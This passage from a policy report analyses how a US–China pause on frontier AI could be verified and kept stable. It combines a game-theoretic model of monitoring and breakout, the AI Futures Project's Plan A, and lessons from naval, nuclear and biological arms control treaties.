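- *m* is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month that it would produce during a breakout.
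- *w* is the response window in months.
- *η* is what each country pays per unit of monitoring.
- *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is.

Gan assumes that *T* is greater than *C*, *C* is greater than *R*, and *R* is greater than *S*, so the game without monitoring is a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of catching a breakout within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets *R* if monitors catch it and *T* if they don't, so a country prefers to comply when

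*C* ≥ *R* × [1 − e^(−*mw*)] + *T* × e^(−*mw*)

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Monitoring must also be cheap enough for both countries to accept. A country gains *C* − *R* from the agreement and pays *ηm*, so it joins only if

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

In Gan's main example, *T* is 3.2, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1.0, *η* is 27 and the window is 12 months. The temptation *ξ* is then ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Deterrence needs at least 0.032 findings per month, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056, so an agreement is possible.

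At the minimum level, monitors have only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough because, compared with complying, a country gains just 0.7 if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. On average, a country that cheats gets 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if it complied.

A breakout that a country attempts anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that the countries would pay for, it succeeds 51 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require about 0.19 findings per month. This would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so monitoring would have to become about 70 percent cheaper. A government that fears a reckless or overconfident rival may therefore reject an agreement that would deter a rational rival.

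### Why the window shrinks

The follower in the example is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because its progress slows as it catches up. At first, 81 percent of that progress comes from adopting the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these are left to adopt as the gap narrows.

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that breaks out later has more chips and closes the gap faster. Monitors then have less time to catch a breakout, so they have to produce findings more often to keep the same chance of catching it in time.

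| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Each country gets 1.0 from a race, so the agreement is worthwhile only while it gives both countries at least that much. With monitoring, this requires a window of at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556), and the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than fund it.

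If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. By then, too little of Gan's planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to finish. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement, because they need a window of 13.8 months and start with only 12.

A slow response also shortens the agreement. If a country needs one month to restart its program, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. A country that had closed its laboratories or dismantled its data centers might need much longer. Cooperation also lasts only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

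### Safety research as part of the agreement

An agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan calculates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying this reduction to the game's risk raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

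Gan assumes that the additional research makes only continued cooperation safer. If it also reduced the danger of a breakout and a race by 32 percent, *T* would rise to 3.52 and *R* to 1.38. The countries would then need a window of 12.6 months, and the agreement would fail from the start. Safety research therefore lengthens the agreement only if a country that cheats loses much of the benefit, perhaps because it loses access to joint projects. But it would be hard to take away what the country had already learned.

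### Nearly equal rivals

Countries that are close in ability have less time to respond. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it does not slow down as it catches up. It can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries cannot reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they can at half that cost, because the shortest workable window is then 3.45 months.

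If the countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The time other countries have to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, but cooperation never begins if six months' worth is enough.

Gan's main example probably overstates the window for the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, close to the lag Gan assumes. But Gan also assumes that the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Chinese companies may learn a great deal from American ones, but they probably do much more original research than that.

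### When resuming the race is too dangerous

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the cheat expects the other country to respond. In Gan's example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and the complying country gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes racing and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. If the risk were 60 percent and nothing else changed, resuming would yield only 0.4. The complying country would then prefer to let the cheat win, and a cheat that knew this would have no reason to fear detection.

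Gan also tests the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart is not credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough for the leader to follow through. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so an agreement can hold only between those two points.

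Extreme danger can also remove the reason to cheat. In the main example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Above 34 percent, *T* would fall below *C* and the game would become a stag hunt, so the countries would need assurance rather than a threat to race.

### What the model leaves out

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values survival compared with control over the future, or how much a unit of monitoring would cost. The general result, that the window shrinks, is more reliable because it holds in every version of the model that has a window at the start. It still depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause.

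Gan assumes that findings are public and always true. Real monitors would sometimes have only an unusual power reading or an anonymous tip, and a false alarm could restart the race. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections expose a state to attack. Including that danger would reduce how much monitoring governments would accept.

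A breakout may also be less useful than the model implies. Gan counts it as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the example, the leader could wait until the 36-month pause ended and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. To benefit, the follower would have to use its temporary lead before then, perhaps to sabotage the leader's program.

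Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country gains by stopping alone. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to expect the other to cooperate. Repeated renewals, which the model does not include, might help by giving both sides more to lose.

### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal also known as Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9 that the nonprofit wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

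The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move almost all of them to data centers that both could audit. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan. The technology to monitor the data centers would take another one to two years to develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that verification was affordable. He estimated that the initial equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

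The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the missing 1.5 percent of the world's frontier chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But training one powerful model is much easier than overtaking every legal project, and it could still be dangerous. By Epoch AI's count, the missing share is about 300,000 chips, and Parshall thinks 20,000 H100s could complete a large training run in two years.

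Plan A could still give the countries more time than Gan's example suggests. In that example, the cheating country can secretly use its whole national program, whereas under Plan A most of its chips would be in monitored data centers. In the simpler version of Gan's formula, which ignores growth in compute, a follower that could use only 1.5 percent of its chips would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspectors can therefore lengthen the response window by controlling most of the chips, even if they never find the rest.

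In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo warned that if the agreement collapsed after several years, the countries might race with ten or a hundred times as much compute as they had at the start. To address this, Plan A calls for destroying the data centers built since the agreement began. That would slow the new race, but only if each country could make sure that the other's data centers were destroyed too, since a country that expected to win would have little reason to destroy its own.

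In Plan A, the AI Futures Project also wants developers to publish their research so that outsiders can check its safety and other countries can catch up. Publication would make secret misconduct easier to recognize, but it would also make the United States and China more equal, which could leave each with less time to respond to a breakout.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute and worry less about stopping better algorithms. Restricting compute would address the main cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model. Another commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers could share. Limits on sharing might delay a breakthrough, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI had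 become.

### How an agreement should end

A pause could end because AI has become safe enough to develop, a deadline has arrived, or a country has left. Finke examined agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending entirely. The agreements mainly cover how a single state can withdraw.

For AI, Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organization would decide what developers must show before governments relax the limits. Governments could then raise the limit on training in steps. They would not have to define safe AI before anyone knows how to build it, but they might later disagree about whether developers had met the conditions. Companies that stood to profit from an early end to the pause would also have reason to influence the organization.

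In Gan's model, a fixed end date for a pause helps discourage breakouts, because a country gains little from one that cannot finish before everyone is free to resume. Gan therefore suggests an earlier restart as one way to protect a long agreement. However, Finke warns that companies could spend the final months preparing to race. The date would also be less of a deterrent if governments expected to renew the pause.

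Plan A schedules a restart in 2040 but allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers do not yet know how to make superintelligence safe. Astral Codex Ten argues against waiting much longer than a decade or two, because the agreement could collapse or algorithms could improve until small, hidden computers were enough. A government might then have to choose between ending the pause before AI was safe and continuing it after verification became unreliable.

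Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. The main example of such circumstances is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice. A longer notice period gives remaining members more time to prepare, but a state that expected a rival to overtake it within six months would be unlikely to wait a year and might cheat instead.

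## What limited arms races between rivals

Great powers limited their arms races several times in the twentieth century, although no one could compel them to. Some of these limits lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union broke one almost from the start. There are few such cases, and none involved a weapon that closely resembles AI, but they show what governments did when they had to rely on each other's restraint.

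### Battleships

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships. Hughes offered to give up 846,000 tons of American ships if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. Half of those American ships were still under construction. Under the treaty they signed in February 1922, the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. These tonnages come from Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

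The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's planners had wanted 70 percent of American strength rather than 60, because they assumed that an attacking fleet needed one and a half times the defender's strength. The United States would have had 1.43 times Japan's strength at 70 percent, just short of that threshold, but had 1.67 times at 60 percent. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on their islands in the western Pacific, which left an American fleet without strong bases near Japan.

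The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so no country could secretly add one. But a country could lie about a ship's size, as Italy did in the 1930s when it claimed that battleships of more than 40,000 tons were within the 35,000-ton limit.

A country that openly broke the Washington Naval Treaty would have had to race against American industry. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding planned to talk sweetly first and, if that failed, say "God damn you, it's a race!" The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a mutual limit would also make the American fleet less of a threat.

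Domestic politics mattered at least as much. Congress was reluctant to spend on the navy, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out that Hughes gave up major bases in Guam and the Philippines because he believed Congress would never pay for them in peacetime. That concession limited something the United States was unlikely to build anyway, although scrapping half-built battleships was a real change.

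The limit also shifted the competition to cruisers and submarines, which navies could still build in any number. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. In London in 1930, Japan accepted a limit of almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make the heavy cruiser limit easier to accept, the United States agreed not to finish its last ones until 1938, so that Japan would still have 72 percent in 1935.

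### Japan leaves

Many Japanese admirals hated the London terms. Prime Minister Hamaguchi won approval for the treaty with the emperor's help, but an ultranationalist shot him soon afterwards and he later died. Opponents of the treaty then drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Ambassador Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". Secretary of State Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of further talks in January 1936 when it didn't get the parity it demanded, and was free of the limits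 at the end of that year.

The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the treaty's collapse only partly to Japan's admirals. Years of haggling over the ratio had made it a measure of status, so Japan found an inferior one harder to accept. Governments had cut naval budgets in the 1920s in the hope of restoring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships seemed to help the economy. American and British leaders were also confident of winning an arms race and made little effort to save the treaty.

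Japan's notice gave the United States two years to respond, but the United States used the time poorly. In 1936, Arms Control Wonk notes, it did not plan to reach even the strength the treaty allowed until 1942. Critics of arms control later blamed the treaties for this, but Henry Stimson, who had negotiated the London treaty, blamed Congress, the president and the public for not building the ships. Early warning that a country is abandoning an AI agreement would likewise help only if other governments were prepared to act.

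### The nuclear build-up

No agreement limited the number of American or Soviet nuclear weapons before 1972. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950, more than 18,000 in 1960 and about 31,000 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet stockpile peaked at roughly 40,000 in 1986.

Better information did not stop the US missile build-up. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped convince US intelligence that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The US government now knew its rival was behind, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 launchers. This is some evidence against the view that rivals mainly need assurance. The United States may have wanted a lead more than mutual restraint, or it may have expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

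Unilateral restraint also had disappointing results. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers in 1967, largely because officials thought more would add little. The Soviet Union kept building and had about 1,500 by 1972.

### The agreements of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defenses against long-range missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles at about what each side had or was already building.

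Limiting defenses gave both sides less reason to add offensive missiles. A hundred interceptors could stop only a small part of an attack with thousands of warheads, so each side could be confident of retaliating even if the other struck first. A large defense might have tempted its owner to strike first and then try to shoot down the victim's surviving missiles. It would also have been extremely expensive, and many Americans did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities.

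The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other with satellites and other remote sensors, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. It suited missile defense because the necessary radars were huge and took years to build. In 1983, American satellites spotted an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied any breach until 1989, when it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The Soviet government also knew that it would have to compete with American technology in missile defense if the treaty collapsed.

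The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea that were not parties to it. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had not yet taken effect.

The freeze on launchers accomplished less, because one launcher could fire a missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target (a MIRV). The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers but put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, so the same launchers eventually carried 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union soon deployed MIRVs too, and the two sides' arsenals of long-range warheads grew by thousands.

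In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States asked for on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union offered a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, but the United States could not have verified it. The Americans were also ahead and reluctant to give up their lead, which lasted only a few years. MIRVs left both countries less secure, because a missile with ten warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully.

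### Destroying missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles there while offering to negotiate, and the first arrived in 1983. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

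Both countries had only recently paid for many of these missiles, so the treaty clearly changed what they did. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the treaty removed American missiles that could have hit Soviet territory within minutes. NATO could have deployed new ones if the Soviet Union had cheated. The threat of deployment alone had not been enough to produce an agreement, since the Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived. The two sides reached agreement after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He wanted to reduce tension and military spending, and he was willing to accept inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

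For 13 years, inspectors from each side visited the other's missile sites, sometimes at short notice. American inspectors were stationed outside a factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union made a permitted missile with a first stage much like the SS-20's. Soviet inspectors watched a missile plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. Banning the whole category made the inspectors' work easier, because a single forbidden missile proved a violation, whereas a numerical limit would have required them to count every missile.

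The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russia's violation. President Trump had also complained that China, which was never a party, could build such missiles freely. In 2025, as Scher and colleagues note, Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

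Russia kept the missile despite five years of American complaints. Finke expects that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they could shut off each other's chips. Russia's conduct suggests that concern for reputation does little to restrain a government already on bad terms with its rivals.

### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under its counting rules, and both met the limit by the end of 2001. It expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. According to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?*, New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and twice-yearly data exchanges, as Straight Arrow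 News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports.

Some of the largest reductions happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither demanded inspections. The American stockpile fell from about 21,000 warheads in 1990 to about 14,000 in 1992. The Cold War was ending, the military had little use for many of these weapons, and both leaders worried about who would control the Soviet weapons if the Soviet Union broke up.

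New START changed much less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 survey of American forces, which Common Dreams (2024) republished, found that the United States had removed 324 launchers and 381 deployed warheads under the treaty. It called the warhead reduction modest, equivalent to about 10 percent of the remaining stockpile. But the treaty capped future growth and let each side see what the other was doing.

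Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. It said it would still keep to the treaty's limits, and in September 2025 it offered to do so for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

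New START expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that Trump called that day for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His administration insists on including China, whose arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035. China replies that it has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia.

| Warheads in early 2026 | Estimated number |
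|---|---|
| World total, including retired warheads | 12,187 |
| World military stockpiles | 9,745 |
| US military stockpile | 3,700 |
| US deployed warheads | 1,700 |
| US retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 1,300 |

The world totals come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same estimate of the American stockpile. The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of the world's warheads, and SIPRI found that both stockpiles stayed roughly stable in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026).

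These estimates are little help in predicting what the two countries will do without a treaty. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) warns that each country could load hundreds of spare warheads onto its existing missiles within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years.

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since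 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive program in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. The convention therefore required the United States to give up very little.

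The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. It created a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other medical products while secretly developing weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked on the program as a whole. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

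The Biological Weapons Convention gave the Soviet Union little reason to comply. No inspectors could visit its laboratories. Other states could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States could not credibly threaten to restart its own program in response, because it did not want biological weapons enough to do so.

Without inspections, the United States also had no good way to prove that it had no secret program. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had one too, until he visited their former facilities in 1991. If enough of his superiors shared that belief, inspections might have removed one of their reasons to cheat, though fear of the United States probably does not explain the whole Soviet program.

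The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for it, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and could expose the secrets of biodefense programs and drug companies.

### What made the limits hold

| Limit | How a rival could answer a breach | Terms | Pressure at home to stop | Verification |
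|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Build more ships | Unequal | Strong | Observation of shipyards and fleets |
| Missile defenses, 1972–2002 | Build its own defenses or more missiles | Equal | Strong in the United States | Satellites |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988–2019 | Deploy new missiles | Equal, at zero | Strong in the Soviet Union under Gorbachev | Inspectors until 2001 |
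| Long-range warheads, 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Load spare warheads | Equal | Moderate | Inspectors until 2020 |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | No credible answer in kind | Equal, at zero | Strong in the United States only | None |

The four limits that great powers largely respected for years all gave the other side a way to detect a major breach and respond to it, but the biological weapons ban provided neither. Satellites or ordinary observation were enough to detect large objects that took a long time to build, so intrusive inspection was not always necessary.

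Equal terms were probably easier to defend at home, and Japan's resentment of its naval ratio contributed to its exit. But the later treaties had equal terms and still ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty because of states outside it, and China was a factor in the end of both the INF Treaty and New START.

Domestic pressure explains much of the timing of these agreements. The naval limits came when voters wanted lower spending, and the INF Treaty came when Gorbachev wanted relief from the arms race. This makes it hard to say how much the treaties themselves accomplished. A reasonable test is whether a treaty made a government stop something it was already paying for. The INF Treaty easily meets this test, as does the part of the Washington treaty that scrapped unfinished battleships. The ABM Treaty probably does too, since the United States was building missile defenses at more than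 one site. For the United States, the bans on Pacific bases and biological weapons mostly fail the test.

Looking only at treaties also makes restraint seem more common than it was. Britain and Germany competed in battleships for more than a decade before the First World War, and talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted a promise of neutrality that Britain would not give. Germany then slowed its naval program, largely because its army needed the money. Cost can slow an arms race without an agreement, but it does not end the rivalry behind the race. India and Pakistan also have no treaty limiting the size of their nuclear arsenals.

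### What carries over to AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe disagree. They argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because inspecting a power plant revealed little about the rest of a country's military, whereas inspecting AI would reveal more.

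AI chips and large data centers are the part of the AI race most like battleships and missile silos. Governments can count them, and few companies can make the chips. But limiting what can be counted tends to move the competition elsewhere. Navies responded to limits on battleships by turning to cruisers, and the superpowers responded to limits on missile silos by putting more warheads on each missile. Under a limit on compute, developers would work on better algorithms, which are harder to observe than cruisers or warheads.

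Frontier data centers can also be built faster than battleships. Finke notes that the quickest took about four months, whereas a battleship took years. An arms limit can hold without slow production if breaking it brings little advantage. Under New START, each side could have added hundreds of warheads within weeks, but the other would still have been able to retaliate.

Secure retaliation is the most important difference between the nuclear and AI arms races. In Gan's main example, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and a 32 percent chance of being caught in time deters a country from trying. If secure retaliation reduced the value of a breakout to 2.6, a 6 percent chance would be enough. If a breakout brought control of the world and was worth 10, the chance would have to be at least 83 percent. Nuclear treaties could work with weak verification because they were near the low end of this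 range. AI's place in the range depends on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had lost the AI race.

AI has civilian uses, which makes it more like biology than like missiles. Biopreparat hid weapons work behind legitimate medical research, and companies' fear for their trade secrets helped defeat inspections. Civilian use also weakens the pressure to save money that helped earlier agreements. Battleships and missiles strained government budgets, but AI companies expect to earn money from the systems that an agreement would restrict.

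Private ownership is a smaller obstacle. The Hercules plant shows that a government can make a contractor accept foreign inspectors at its gates. But Hercules made missiles for one customer, the US government. An AI developer has many customers and investors, and its most valuable secrets may be inside the computers that inspectors want to check.

States might more easily agree to limit narrow military uses of AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (November 2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Such a commitment might hold mostly because it would require little of them, since none is likely to want a computer error to start a nuclear war. It would be hard to verify, and SIPRI already describes the extent of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty.

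Supporters of an AI agreement can point to the INF Treaty, under which two hostile powers destroyed thousands of working missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, with no authority above them. Sceptics can answer that neither power gave up a chance at a decisive advantage, since both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. This objection is persuasive against a treaty that would stop a government from winning outright, but much weaker if neither government believes that an AI lead would let it disarm the other.

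Even if the United States and China reached an agreement, they would have to deal with countries outside it. China was outside the nuclear treaties that limited only the United States and Russia, and its growing arsenal gave the United States a reason to stop accepting those limits. A third country that approached the frontier of AI could strain an agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

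## What kept other states from building nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 only nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many other countries never wanted the bomb, but some started to build one and stopped. No supranational authority could compel them to stop, so their cases are the best evidence on whether rewards and threats from other states can substitute for such an authority.

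### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It allows five members to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

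The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), records the parties' belief that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war. If so, restraint is a public good. Civil nuclear technology can serve as a selective incentive for restraint because suppliers can refuse to sell it to states that seek nuclear weapons.

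In practice, suppliers have not reserved civil nuclear assistance for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined, and the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full inspections, so India got much of the benefit promised to members while keeping its weapons.

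Some states mainly wanted assurance that a neighbor was not building nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which had both worked on nuclear technology outside the NPT, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's sites, and both joined the treaty later that decade. Neither needed a threat from a stronger state to keep their agreement, which fits the view that some rivals need assurance more than punishment.

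### Did civil help spread weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether rewarding countries with civil nuclear help made them more likely to pursue weapons. He analyzed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a power reactor raised the risk.

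A government may seek civil nuclear help because it already wants a bomb, so the correlation could overstate the effect of the help. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, finds that countries with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programs make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may need foreign fuel and parts.

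Both effects could be real, depending on what the supplier provides. A supplier can stop sending the new fuel a reactor needs, but it cannot take back the training it gave scientists. Similarly, lending compute is safer than giving it away because the lender can withdraw it.

### What the inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear facilities. A state must report its nuclear material, provide the designs of its facilities and let inspectors in to check both. Inspectors can measure the material and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved it.

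This system works best at sites that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the activities they had been checking. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) warns that the Agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear activities in Iran until the country applies the protocol again.

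When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that there was a breach, it must inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. If the state does not correct the problem, the Board can also suspend or end the IAEA's assistance (Fisher 2023). It cannot force its way into a building or impose trade sanctions. The Vienna research center VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

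### The veto

The Security Council comes closest to a supranational authority, because its decisions bind every UN member and it can order sanctions or authorize force. But each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they are the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

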